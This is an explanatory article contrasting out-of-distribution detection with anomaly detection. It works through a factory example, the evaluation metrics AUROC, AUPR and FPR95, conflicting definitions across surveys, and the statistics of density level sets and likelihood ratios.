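# Out-of-distribution detection and anomaly detection: how their goals, assumptions and tests differ

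## The two problems and the terms they share

Anomaly detection is the search for observations that depart considerably from what is normal. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, trace its first formal definitions to the nineteenth century and list current uses such as detecting payment fraud, network intrusion, damaged goods and disease. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is much newer. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, date the term to 2017 and connect it with a known fault of neural-network classifiers. Given an image that shows none of the classes in its training data, a classifier still picks one of them, often with high confidence. An OOD detector should catch such inputs so that the system can decline to answer or hand the case to a person.

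Methods in both fields build a model from ordinary data and flag inputs that fit it poorly, but the flags serve different purposes in each field.

### The factory example

A camera above a conveyor belt photographs metal nuts and sends every photograph to two systems. The first is a defect detector, which engineers built using only photographs of defect-free nuts because defects are scarce and nobody can list them all in advance. The second is a classifier, which engineers trained on labelled photographs to sort nuts into small, medium and large. All the training photographs come from the same belt under the same lamp. Both systems then receive four new inputs.

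| Input | Defect detector should | Size sorter should |
|---|---|---|
| Scratched nut | raise an alarm | give its size |
| Sound nut with a rare but acceptable tint | let it pass | give its size |
| Glove | raise an alarm | give no size and raise an alarm |
| Ordinary nut under a new lamp | let it pass | give its size |

The two columns differ on the scratched nut. A scratch makes a nut defective but doesn't change its width, so the sorter can and should still sort it by size. Both systems should raise an alarm for the glove, one because it is not a sound nut and the other because none of the three sizes is correct for it. The tinted nut is unusual, but rarity alone is not a defect, and the factory has decided to sell such nuts. The new lamp changes the photograph but not the nut.

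The last row is less firm than the others, because if the sorter misjudges sizes under the new lamp, an alarm would be safer than a wrong answer. Yang and colleagues make a similar exception for high-risk uses such as medical image classification, where designers may want a model to reject anything that deviates from its training data.

More generally, the same survey notes that anomaly detection treats normal (expected) data as one group, even if they contain several kinds of thing, whereas OOD detection usually accompanies a classifier and must not impair the classifier's performance on inputs it can handle.

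### Distribution, density and shift

A probability distribution describes what a source produces and how often. Here the source is the production line, its lamp and its camera, and the training photographs are a sample of its output. In-distribution (ID) data come from the same distribution as the training data, while out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a different one.

Density, written p(x), describes how concentrated a distribution is around a point x. Suppose the engineers measure tint on a scale where sound nuts average 0 and follow the usual bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. About 95% of nuts then fall between −1.96 and 1.96. The density at a tint of 3 is about 90 times lower than at 0, but the line still occasionally produces such nuts, so they are rare in-distribution inputs. Density is not a probability, because the chance of a tint of exactly 3 is zero and only a range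 of tints has a probability above zero.

Ruff and colleagues formally define an anomaly as any point x where p⁺(x) ≤ τ, with p⁺ the density of normal data and τ a small cut-off. If the engineers set the limits on the tint scale at ±1.96, they flag one sound nut in twenty. The formula doesn't include the factory's decision that the tint is acceptable, so that decision has to enter some other way, such as through the choice of what to measure.

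Many detectors use the negative logarithm of the density, −log p(x), which information theorists call surprisal. In an example with two measurements per item from *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, Dietterich (2021) drew 100 points from a bell-shaped distribution centred on (2, 2) and estimated its density from them. The surprisal was 2.229 at the estimated centre and 9.635 at the point (3, −2). The gap of about 7.4 means that the density is about 1,600 times lower at the second point. Estimating a density is far harder for photographs, which have many thousands of measurements, one or more for each pixel.

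The glove and the new lamp both take the photographs away from the training distribution, but in different ways. The glove is a semantic shift, which changes what the inputs are, as when a new class arrives. The lamp is a covariate shift, which changes how inputs look while their classes stay the same. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for OOD detectors on images, still count covariate-shifted inputs as ID because they hold that a classifier should recognise a blurry dog as a dog. By that rule, the nut under the new lamp is ID for the sorter, although its photograph strictly comes from a changed distribution. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, instead counts dogs that look very different from the training dogs as OOD.

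Some OOD inputs are harder to spot than others. For the sorter, a steel washer would be near-OOD because it resembles a nut, while the glove is far-OOD.

Ruff and colleagues make a similar distinction for anomalies, between sensory ones, such as a cut in the weave of a carpet, and semantic ones, such as a dog among cats. The scratch is a sensory anomaly. Yang and colleagues treat sensory anomalies as covariate shift, which puts the scratch in the same category as the new lamp. But the defect detector must flag the scratch and ignore the lamp. Measuring how far a photograph departs from the training data is not enough to separate the two, so the designers have to build in some idea of which changes in appearance matter.

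### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Nearly all detectors in both fields have the same last step. They give each input x a score S(x), and an alarm follows when the score reaches a threshold λ:

- if S(x) ≥ λ, raise an alarm;
- if S(x) < λ, accept the input.

The defect detector's score might be surprisal. The sorter's score might be the negative of the highest probability that the classifier gives to any of the three sizes, so that an unsure classifier yields a high score. Some methods instead give low scores to suspicious inputs, so anyone comparing published code has to check which convention each method uses.

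Suppose the sorter's alarm scores 24 photographs, 20 of nuts and 4 of foreign objects. From most to least suspicious, the ranking is the glove, a rag, a nut, a bolt, seven more nuts, a washer in twelfth place, and the other twelve nuts. The foreign objects are the positive class, the one the alarm should catch.

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of positives that the detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of negatives that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are positives. All three depend on the detector's threshold.

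| Alarm on | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| the top 2 | 2/4 = 0.50 | 0/20 = 0 | 2/2 = 1.00 |
| the top 5 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 2/20 = 0.10 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| the top 12 | 4/4 = 1.00 | 8/20 = 0.40 | 4/12 = 0.33 |

To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. This plot is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and AUROC is the area under it. AUROC also equals the probability that a random positive gets a more suspicious score than a random negative, which makes it easy to calculate by hand. Four foreign objects and 20 nuts form 80 pairs. The glove and the rag each outrank all 20 nuts, the bolt outranks 19 and the washer outranks 12, so the detector ranks 71 of the 80 pairs correctly and its AUROC is 0.89. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and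 a perfect detector would give 1.

AUPR is the area under the curve of precision against the true positive rate, also called recall. A common way to compute it is to average the precision at each rank where a positive appears. Here those precisions are 1/1, 2/2, 3/4 and 4/12, and their average is 0.77. Random scores would give roughly the share of positives among all the inputs, here 4 in 24, or 0.17. AUPR therefore depends on the mix of inputs in the test, and precision tends to fall as positives become rarer. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, recommend AUPR for that reason when anomalies are infrequent. Their tests had one OOD input for every five ID inputs, the same ratio as the belt in this example.

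FPR95 uses a single strict threshold. In most OOD benchmarks, it is the share of OOD inputs that the system accepts when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. Here, that means accepting 19 of the 20 nuts. The strictest threshold that does so rejects the nut in third place, along with the glove, the rag and the bolt, but accepts the washer. One of the four OOD inputs is accepted, so FPR95 is 1/4, or 0.25. Lower is better.

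None of these numbers measures how often the sorter assigns nuts the right size. Researchers usually report that accuracy separately. Some also report the correct classification rate at a stated FPR, which counts only ID inputs that the system both accepts and classifies correctly.

Defect detectors often have to locate a fault as well as detect it. *Multi-AD* (2026), which tests a detector on medical and industrial images, distinguishes image-level AUROC, which measures how well whole images are separated into normal and anomalous, from pixel-level AUROC, which measures the same for individual pixels. Because pixel-level AUROC gives every pixel equal weight, detecting one large dent can make up for missing many small scratches. AU-PRO corrects for this by averaging the detected share of each defective region over all regions. It is the area under the curve of this average against the false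 positive rate, often only up to a low rate such as 5% of normal pixels.

These measures also disagree on a real benchmark with a change like the new lamp. MVTec AD 2, a dataset from the machine-vision company MVTec, shows normal and defective objects under several kinds of lighting, some of them absent from the training data. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) compares two versions of one defect detector on it. Under the first changed lighting, one version lost 5.07 percentage points of image-level AUROC and 4.28 points of AU-PRO, while the other lost less AUROC (1.72 points) but more AU-PRO (9.26 points). Under the second changed lighting, image-level AUROC hardly changed. These figures are rough because there are only 4 to 12 normal images for each object and lighting condition.

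The comparison also sets sound objects against defective ones only within each lighting condition, so it misses one way a new lamp can do harm. If the lamp raised every score by the same amount, AUROC within that condition would not change, but a detector using the old threshold might flag every sound nut on the belt.

### Which input counts as positive

The count above treated the suspicious input as positive. Many papers do the reverse. AUROC stays the same if the scores also change sign, but AUPR can change. Making nuts the positive class raises the AUPR of the same ranking from 0.77 to 0.97, mostly because nuts are so common. Careful authors therefore label the two versions AUPR-In and AUPR-Out, according to whether ID or OOD inputs are the positives.

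The meaning of FPR95 depends on which class is treated as positive. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) and *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) treat ID inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted, as defined above. Hendrycks and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs that raise a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of the anomalies. To catch 95% of four foreign objects, the sorter has to catch all four, including the washer, and it then also flags eight nuts. FPR95 is therefore 0.40 instead of 0.25 for the same detector and the same photographs.

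The choice of positive class differs even between versions of one benchmark. *OpenOOD* (2022) counts ID inputs as positive, but a year later Zhang and colleagues counted OOD inputs as positive in version 1.5. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a group of medical imaging benchmarks, mixes the two conventions: it labels OOD inputs as positive but measures the false positive rate at the point where 95% of ID data are correctly classified. Read literally, that rate would be 5% for every detector, so the figure presumably means the share of OOD inputs accepted as ID. In anomaly detection, *Multi-AD* treats anomalies as positive, whereas Yang and colleagues describe the evaluation with normal data as positive. Comparing FPR95 or AUPR across papers therefore requires checking the convention in each.

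### The usual short contrast

People often summarize the difference by saying that anomaly detection looks for rare points within one distribution, while OOD detection looks for inputs from outside it. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) are more cautious in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They say that anomalies may lie in low-density regions of the training distribution and do not necessarily mean that any shift has occurred.

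This is one convention among several. Dietterich, for example, defines an anomaly as a point from a different process than the one that produced the ordinary data, which is close to what others call OOD. The factory example fits the short contrast only in part. The tinted nut is a rare point within the distribution and the glove comes from outside it, as the contrast requires, but the defect detector should let the tinted nut pass. It should catch the scratched nut, whose scratch may come from a worn tool or a fall from the belt, neither of which was involved in making the sound nuts in the training photographs.

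## How surveys and papers define the two tasks

Statisticians have long asked where odd observations come from. They have screened data for extreme values for some 250 years, according to the review *On the Nature and Types of Anomalies* (2020). The review assumes that anomalies are both rare and different. An observation can be one without the other, and much of the disagreement over definitions comes from authors who require only one of these conditions.

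### The older names

Grubbs (1974), in *Procedures for Detecting Outlying Observations in Samples*, calls an observation an outlier if it "appears to deviate markedly from other members of the sample". Grubbs says it may be an extreme case of the ordinary random variation in the data, in which case the experimenter should keep it. It may also result from a faulty procedure or a recording error, in which case it probably comes from "a different process or universe". In today's terms, the first is a rare in-distribution input and the second comes from another distribution. Grubbs calls both outliers because the experimenter can't tell at the start which it is.

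One of the report's examples has ten measurements of the breaking strength of copper wire. Nine lie between 568 and 584 pounds, and the tenth is 596. The test divides the distance between the suspect value and the mean by the standard deviation of the sample:

T = (596 − 575.2) / 8.70 = 2.39

If all ten values came from one bell-shaped distribution, a T this large would turn up in fewer than 5% of samples, so Grubbs recommends investigating the value. A quicker test compares the gap between the two highest values (12 pounds) with the distance from the highest to the second lowest (26 pounds). The ratio is 0.462, just under the threshold of 0.477 for the same 5% level. The wire is therefore an outlier by the first test but not by the second, and neither test can show what happened to it. A value can also have a different source without looking unusual. Grubbs advises experimenters to discard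 a result whenever they believe that the procedure went badly wrong, even if the number agrees with all the others.

The statistician Douglas Hawkins defined an outlier as an observation that deviates so much as to "arouse suspicions that it was generated by a different mechanism". *Anomaly Detection in Univariate Time-series* (2020) quotes this definition next to the one Grubbs used. Hawkins's definition treats deviation as evidence that a different mechanism may have produced the observation.

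According to *Outlier Detection as Instance Selection Method for Feature Selection in Time Series* (2021), a 2009 survey by Chandola and colleagues instead describes the task as finding patterns that do not match expected normal behaviour. This definition does not mention density or source, and someone must still decide what to expect, as the factory did with its tinted nuts.

Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*, trace OOD detection to novelty detection and open-set recognition, in which a classifier must also detect inputs from classes it was not trained on. In that earlier work, the unknown inputs still resembled the training data in style. In the 2017 paper that introduced OOD detection, Hendrycks and Gimpel used far more varied test inputs. Li and colleagues call OOD detection "related but distinct" from anomaly detection.

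### A rare cat and a dog

Ruff and colleagues report that some other authors distinguish between anomalies, outliers and novelties, and they illustrate the distinction with cats as the normal data. A dog is an anomaly because it comes from a different distribution. A LaPerm, a rare breed of cat, is an outlier because it comes from the distribution of cats but has a low probability there. A new breed of cat is a novelty because the distribution of cats has changed to include a new region.

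Analysts may respond differently to a data point depending on whether they call it an anomaly, an outlier or a novelty. They often hope to find anomalies, such as a patient who survives a disease unusually long. They frequently regard outliers as noise and remove them before the main analysis. A novelty means that the model needs an update.

Ruff and colleagues then drop the distinction and call all three anomalies, because all three lie where the density of normal data is low and the methods for finding them are essentially the same. That is a fair reason to cover them in one review, but they are still different problems. Someone who wants to catch dogs and keep every cat gets little help from a method that flags LaPerms as well as dogs.

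Dietterich co-wrote that review, but his 2021 lecture on anomaly detection defines an anomaly by the process that generated it. By that definition, a LaPerm cat is not an anomaly, however rare the breed is. Surprisal, one of the scores in the same lecture, would still be high for a LaPerm, so the cat could score as an anomaly without meeting the definition. Li and colleagues allow the opposite case, in which an input counts as an anomaly although no shift has occurred.

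| Definition or usage | LaPerm among cats | Dog among cats |
|---|---|---|
| Three-way usage | outlier | anomaly |
| Ruff and colleagues' own usage | anomaly, if its density is low enough | anomaly, if its density is low enough |
| Dietterich | ordinary cat | anomaly |
| Li and colleagues | possibly an anomaly, not OOD | OOD, possibly also an anomaly |
| The usual short contrast | anomaly | OOD |

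These definitions use "anomaly" in conflicting ways. In the short contrast, an anomaly is a rare point within one distribution, which would be an outlier in the three-way usage. An anomaly in the three-way usage is an OOD input in the short contrast.

*Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Hojjati, Ho and Armanfard, 2022) still distinguishes anomalies, outliers and novelties, although it cites the review that set this distinction aside. In its example, the normal data are horses, so a zebra is an anomaly, a Falabella (a very small breed) is an outlier and a new breed is a novelty. The paper adds OOD detection as a fourth task, in which a classifier with several labelled classes should detect an input that belongs to none of them, such as a flower shown to a classifier of animals. The zebra also fits this definition if the classifier sorts horses by breed, so whether it is an anomaly or an OOD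 input depends on whether someone has divided the horses into labelled classes.

*Meta-survey on outlier and anomaly detection* (2023) finds more agreement on the three-way usage than on another scheme that separates the terms by training labels. That scheme uses "outlier" for unsupervised problems and "anomaly" and "novelty" for supervised ones. Other terms in the literature include "rogue values", "mavericks" and "dirty data".

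### Four questions that sort the tasks

Yang and colleagues tried to clarify the terminology with a framework they call generalized OOD detection. It treats anomaly detection, novelty detection, open-set recognition, OOD detection and outlier detection as special cases of one task and distinguishes them by four questions.

1. Should the system detect semantic shift or covariate shift?
2. Do the ordinary data form one class or several?
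3. Must the system also classify the ordinary inputs?
4. Does the system receive all the data at once, or does it train on one set and then meet new inputs?

The answer to the second question depends on how the designers treat the data. For example, a detector that flags anything that is not a hotdog should treat French and American hotdogs as one class.

| Task | Shift to detect | Ordinary data | Also classifies? | Data |
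|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory anomaly detection | covariate | one group | no | train, then test |
| Semantic anomaly detection | semantic | usually one class | no | train, then test |
| Novelty detection | semantic | one class or several | no | train, then test |
| Open-set recognition | semantic | several classes | yes | train, then test |
| OOD detection | mainly semantic | usually several classes | yes, except in some density-based methods | train, then test |
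| Outlier detection | either | the majority of the observations | no | all at once |

Yang and colleagues give semantic anomaly detection and novelty detection the same definition and separate them mostly by attitude. People who look for anomalies tend to suspect an error or fraud, while people who look for novelties want material to learn from. Novelty detection with several classes and open-set recognition can use the same detection test. With MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, researchers train a system on six of the ten digits and check whether it detects the other four. In open-set recognition, the system must also name the six digits correctly.

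Open-set recognition and OOD detection differ more in research convention than in definition. Open-set researchers usually split the classes of one dataset into known and unknown, while OOD researchers take the unknown inputs from other datasets. Open-set researchers also discourage the use of extra training data, which some OOD detectors use, and OOD detection covers more kinds of learning task. Yang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that both fields tackle the same problem. Dietterich largely agrees, saying that the two problems have identical goals and that the key difference is how researchers test their methods.

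The third question accounts for most of the difference between anomaly detection and OOD detection. The factory's size sorter clearly fits the OOD row. The defect detector belongs in two rows because it has to catch both the scratch and the glove.

The difference largely disappears when authors leave the classifier out. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025), a theoretical paper, the learner sees training inputs from a distribution D_in. At test time, inputs come from the mixture

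D_α = (1 − α)·D_in + α·D_out

where α is the probability that an input is OOD. The learner has to decide which of the two distributions produced each input, and the main analysis ignores class labels. Dietterich sets out anomaly detection in the same way, with training data from a nominal distribution and test data from a mixture of nominal and anomalous points. On paper, these are one problem under two names.

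### A survey that draws the line elsewhere

Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, sort the tasks by whether the training set is clean. Anomaly detection starts from unfiltered data that may contain some anomalies, while novelty detection, open-set recognition and OOD detection start from ordinary data only. They treat novelty detection as open-set recognition with a single known class.

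By this rule, the factory's defect detector does novelty detection, because the engineers trained it on defect-free nuts. But Salehi and colleagues say the anomaly detection setting is more common in industrial defect detection. Yang and colleagues associate contaminated datasets with outlier detection instead, and Dietterich uses "anomaly detection" whether the training data is clean or contaminated. Isolation between research groups can't fully explain the disagreement, because Yixuan Li, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, co-wrote both the Salehi and Yang surveys.

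Contamination matters in practice because a detector that learns from data with hidden defects may treat those defects as normal, whatever its designers call the task. But using contamination to distinguish "anomaly" from "novelty" is a convention, and Salehi and colleagues themselves observe that authors use the names interchangeably. They also found that using outside examples to improve a detector is called outlier exposure in one literature and background modelling in another, and is very similar to semi-supervised anomaly detection in a third.

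Surveys can show how authors use a term, and they can propose a more consistent usage. Showing that two tasks differ in substance requires testing whether detectors built for one fail on the other, even if a survey lists the tasks in separate rows of a table.

### Inputs a model cannot or does not want to handle

Yang and colleagues give a second definition of OOD detection, based on the model instead of the data. An input is OOD if the model "cannot or does not want to generalize" to it. Semantic shift falls under "cannot", because an image classifier can't correctly label an object from a new class. "Does not want to" covers decisions by the designers, who may want a medical classifier to be cautious or a game-playing system to stop when its environment changes.

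As a result, the same image can be OOD for one classifier and in-distribution for another, even though the shift in the data is identical. For example, a scan from a hospital's new machine is OOD if the classifier's designers want it to be cautious, but in-distribution if they want it to work on any machine.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) applies a similar idea to machines such as self-driving vehicles. Developers first state an operational design domain, the conditions under which they claim the system is safe. The OOD detector must then detect when the system leaves those conditions. This resembles the 2009 survey's "expected normal behaviour", because in both cases somebody specifies what is acceptable before the detector runs.

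The first half of the definition is hard to apply. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) points out that an image of a dinosaur is clearly OOD for a classifier that has no dinosaur class, but that nobody can say exactly how much distortion makes an ordinary image OOD. One solution is to call a set of images OOD if the classifier's accuracy on it falls below a chosen level. This can reveal that a system is getting worse over time, but it can't be used to decide whether a particular image is OOD, which is what most detectors have to do. Another group asked two people to label images as OOD and kept only those on which both agreed. This makes the test cleaner, but it doesn't settle whether the doubtful images are OOD.

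In *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal object to the basic definition of OOD as any difference in distribution. They worry that researchers may make progress on one kind of OOD data and believe they have made progress on all kinds. They separate four kinds, which they call transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions, and ask researchers to state which shifts their work considers.

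### Class names in place of training data

Vision-language models changed the definition again. The best known in this literature is CLIP, which compares images with text. To build a classifier, a user can type the class names, and CLIP picks the one that best fits each image. It may need no example images for the task.

*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) defines an OOD input for a vision language model as one that belongs to none of the classes the user names. If a user types "cat" and "dog" to sort photographs of pets, a photograph of a horse is OOD. If the user then adds "horse" to the list, the same photograph becomes in-distribution, although nobody has retrained the model and no distribution of images has changed.

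CLIP learned from a vast range of images that very probably included horses, so a photograph of a horse doesn't count as OOD by differing from the training data. Nor does it clearly count as something the model cannot generalize to, because CLIP may well recognise the horse. The photograph is OOD only because the user's list of classes doesn't include horses. The "distribution" in the name now refers to the classes on that list.

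Miyai and colleagues argue that the definition of anomaly detection did not need to change, because people have always decided in advance what counts as normal for a specific purpose, such as industrial inspection. A dent is a defect whether or not the model has seen dents before. The new definition of OOD detection brings it closer to anomaly detection, since a person now sets the limits there too. The two tasks still differ in their required output, since much defect detection includes locating the defect, while OOD detection with CLIP does not locate anything.

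The same survey counts papers on vision-language models at leading venues up to June 2024. It lists 13 on OOD detection, six on sensory anomaly detection, two on semantic anomaly or novelty detection, one on outlier detection and none on open-set recognition. One paper appears under both kinds of anomaly detection. Miyai and colleagues conclude that OOD detection and sensory anomaly detection are the active fields, and that open-set recognition has merged into OOD detection.

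The count is zero because the label went out of use. Researchers still split the classes of one dataset into known and unknown, but they call the task "hard OOD detection". Semantic anomaly detection with one normal class declined because methods already scored around 99% on its common datasets, which left little to improve. The survey covers only image tasks and one family of models. Three of the older taxonomy's four authors also worked on the survey, so it extends their framework and does not test it independently.

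### Usage in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers haven't settled on one convention. Valdenegro-Toro wrote in November 2026 that the training set defines what is OOD, and counts any input dissimilar to it as OOD, whether its label or its features are new. Miyai and colleagues found this definition unworkable for CLIP. *Epistemic Deep Learning*, a 2025 thesis, also applies "OOD" to both unfamiliar classes and unfamiliar scenarios.

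Authors also disagree about which term is broader. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* places anomaly detection under OOD detection, along with novelty detection, outlier detection and open-set recognition. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, describe anomaly detection as the broader field. They work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards. They define OOD detection as detecting departures from the system's training distribution, while anomaly detection also covers other faults and disturbances that may harm the system's behaviour.

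Their benchmark uses terms from both tasks. It tests eight OOD detectors on a simulated lunar lander, using nine "anomaly injectors" that disturb the observations, timing, actions or physics of the simulation. The detectors then return an "anomaly score" for each moment. Mixing the terms is easy to defend here because an injected disturbance comes from a different process than the undisturbed flights, so it is an anomaly by Dietterich's definition and an OOD condition by the usual one. The two definitions would differ on rare but genuine flights labelled as anomalies, but the test contains none.

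In their review of 3D applications, Li, Kang and colleagues assign semantic shift to OOD detection and covariate shift to anomaly detection, but not all of their examples of OOD inputs fit this division. They list unseen classes, changes of weather or lighting, and "anomalous samples", such as a vehicle with an unusually large bullbar. The vehicle still belongs to a known class, so their division would make it a case for anomaly detection.

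Astronomers use the words differently again. *SNAD* (Pruzhinskaya, Ishida and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that searches sky surveys for unusual objects. The paper calls anything with a high score an outlier and reserves "anomaly" for what interests a scientist. Its anomalies include things that no theory predicts, things that theory predicts but nobody has confirmed, and known types that are rare. Kilonovae, of which astronomers have confidently confirmed only about a dozen, belong to the last group. In the three-way usage, a rare example of a known type would instead be an outlier, like the LaPerm.

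Much of what the algorithms flag is of no astronomical interest. In one of the team's earlier studies, 68% of the outliers were spurious light curves (false records of how an object's brightness changed). Pruzhinskaya and colleagues conclude that the definition of an anomaly depends on the expert and the task. For example, when they needed image artefacts to train other software, they ran the search again and treated the artefacts as the anomalies.

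## What the mathematics says about rare and out-of-distribution inputs

Ruff and colleagues define anomalies as inputs whose density is at or below a threshold, p(x) ≤ τ, while OOD inputs are usually defined only by their source. For simple normal distributions, we can calculate how badly a detector suited to one definition performs under the other.

### Density level sets

Here p(x) is the density of the ordinary data, which papers call either normal or in-distribution, and A is the set of anomalies. The inputs that pass form the set C = {x : p(x) > τ}, which statisticians call a density level set. If p were the height of the land on a map, C would be all the land above one contour line.

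Engineers usually set τ by choosing a false alarm rate α and finding the threshold that leaves a share 1 − α of the ordinary inputs inside C. For a standard bell curve and α = 5%, C runs from −1.96 to 1.96, and τ is 0.058, the density at both ends. Nobody knows p for a real production line, so engineers estimate it and take the threshold from a sample. With 1,000 photographs of sound nuts, they would sort the estimated densities and set τ at the 50th lowest. These photographs should be separate from those used to fit the density, because a flexible model can fit its training data too closely.

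According to Ruff and colleagues, a high α suits tasks where a missed anomaly does serious harm, such as medical diagnosis, and a low α suits monitoring, where inputs arrive in large numbers. On a belt that carries 100,000 sound nuts a day, an α of 5% means 5,000 false alarms a day. They also note that estimating a whole density takes more data than the task needs, because it means finding the level sets for every α at once. Some methods therefore learn the boundary of a single level set, but a boundary alone gives only a yes or no and doesn't rank the inputs as a density does.

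All of this relies on the concentration assumption that, for some τ, the set C is not empty and takes up only a small volume of the input space. Normal data may occur anywhere, as with the bell curve, which never reaches zero, but most of it must fall within a limited region. The assumption does not require anomalies to be concentrated. If sound nuts were equally likely to have any tint on the scale, all tints would have the same density and no threshold could distinguish between them.

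A false alarm rate doesn't by itself determine which inputs to flag. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that there are infinitely many ways to set aside 5% of a distribution. On the standard bell curve, a detector could flag 5% of the ordinary data by flagging everything beyond ±1.96, everything above 1.645, or everything between −0.063 and 0.063. Only the first rule accepts a level set, which is the smallest region that contains 95% of the data. It is 3.92 units long, while the regions the other two rules accept are infinitely long.

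### The likelihood ratio

For OOD detection, the best of these rules depends on which OOD inputs arrive. Let p_in be the density of the ID data and p_out the density of the OOD data. The likelihood ratio

L(x) = p_out(x) / p_in(x)

measures how much more concentrated the OOD data are around x than the ID data. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result in statistics, flagging the inputs with the highest ratio catches the largest possible share of OOD inputs at any given false alarm rate. Scott and Blanchard (2009), in *Novelty detection*, build their analysis on it. The reasoning is like shopping on a fixed budget. Each region that a detector flags costs some false alarms and brings in some OOD inputs, so it makes sense to start with the regions that bring in the most per false alarm.

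Take ID inputs X from the standard bell curve, N(0, 1), and OOD inputs Y from N(2, 1), a curve of the same width centred at 2. The density score is the surprisal −log p_in(x), which equals x²/2 plus a constant, so it ranks inputs by their distance from 0. Its AUROC is the probability that Y lies farther from 0 than X. Because Y² − X² = (Y − X)(Y + X), this happens when Y − X and Y + X have the same sign. Both follow a bell curve with mean 2 and variance 2, and they are independent. Each is positive with probability Φ(2/√2) = 0.9214, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. So

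AUROC of the density score = 0.9214² + 0.0786² = 0.855.

The likelihood ratio in this example is exp(2x − 2), which increases with x, so the ratio score ranks inputs by x. Its AUROC is the probability that Y is greater than X, which is Φ(2/√2), or 0.921.

At a 5% false-alarm rate, the density score flags every input below −1.96 or above 1.96 and catches 51.6% of the OOD inputs. Only about 1 in 27,000 OOD inputs lies below −1.96, so the lower threshold produces half of the false alarms but almost no detections. The ratio score flags only inputs above 1.645 and catches 63.9% of the OOD inputs at the same false-alarm rate.

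The density score can also fail completely. Suppose the OOD inputs follow a bell curve centred at 0 with a standard deviation of only 0.1, as they might if a tint sensor stuck near its average reading. Every such reading comes from a broken sensor, but none is in a sparse part of the ID distribution. If Y = 0.1·Z, with Z another standard bell-curve variable, Y lies farther from 0 than X when |X/Z| is below 0.1. The ratio of two independent standard bell-curve variables follows what statisticians call a Cauchy distribution, which gives

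AUROC of the density score = (2/π) · arctan(0.1) = 0.063.

That is far worse than chance, because the score ranks the OOD inputs among the least suspicious. The likelihood ratio is now 10·exp(−49.5x²), which is highest at x = 0, so scoring by the ratio reverses the ranking and gives an AUROC of 0.937. At a 5% false alarm rate, it flags readings between −0.063 and 0.063 and catches 46.9% of the faulty ones.

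| Inputs flagged | False alarms | Caught from N(2, 1) | Caught from the stuck sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| beyond ±1.96 (low density) | 5% | 51.6% | practically none |
| above 1.645 | 5% | 63.9% | practically none |
| between −0.063 and 0.063 | 5% | 0.7% | 46.9% |

The second rule is best for one kind of OOD data and the third for the other. More generally, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that practically any score does no better than chance on some OOD distribution, even if the designer knows p_in exactly. They conclude that researchers have to state which OOD distributions they care about before they compare scores.

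Li and colleagues found a similar dependence in trained image classifiers. They scored each image by how far its features inside the classifier were from those of the training data. Keeping only the combinations of features that best separated a given OOD dataset raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But combinations chosen for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others, and choosing them required OOD images that engineers usually don't have in advance.

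### Low density as a default guess

A designer who knows nothing about p_out might assume that it is uniform over the range of possible inputs. The range has to be finite, because no probability distribution is uniform over an infinite line. The likelihood ratio is then a constant divided by p_in(x), so thresholding the density p_in(x) is equivalent to the likelihood-ratio test. Scott and Blanchard say that most work on novelty detection implicitly assumes a uniform p_out.

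Le Lan and Dinh trace this reading to Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994). Bishop wanted to know when people could rely on a trained neural network in routine use, and studied how the novelty of an input relates to the reliability of the network's output, using the monitoring of oil flow in pipelines as a test case. Bishop called this novelty detection. Researchers would now call it OOD detection, a term that appeared more than 20 years later.

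In *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005) detect anomalies by training a classifier. They choose a reference distribution μ, measure the density h of the real data relative to it, and define an input x as anomalous if h(x) ≤ ρ for some threshold ρ. They then generate artificial data from μ and train a classifier to tell real from artificial. If real and artificial data are mixed in the ratio 1 to ρ, the best possible classifier labels an input "real" exactly when h(x) > ρ.

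For example, let μ be uniform over tints from −10 to 10, so its density is 0.05. The density of sound nuts at ±1.96 is 0.0584, or 1.17 times as high. A classifier trained on 117 artificial tints for every 100 real ones should therefore accept the tints between −1.96 and 1.96, the same level set as before.

Steinwart and colleagues emphasize that μ and ρ together define what counts as an anomaly. Several popular methods, including k-nearest-neighbour density estimates, implicitly treat μ as uniform, so the user chooses only ρ. A uniform μ may be reasonable for one measurement such as tint, but it is an odd guess for photographs, because an image whose pixels take all values equally often looks like television static rather than a glove or a scratched nut.

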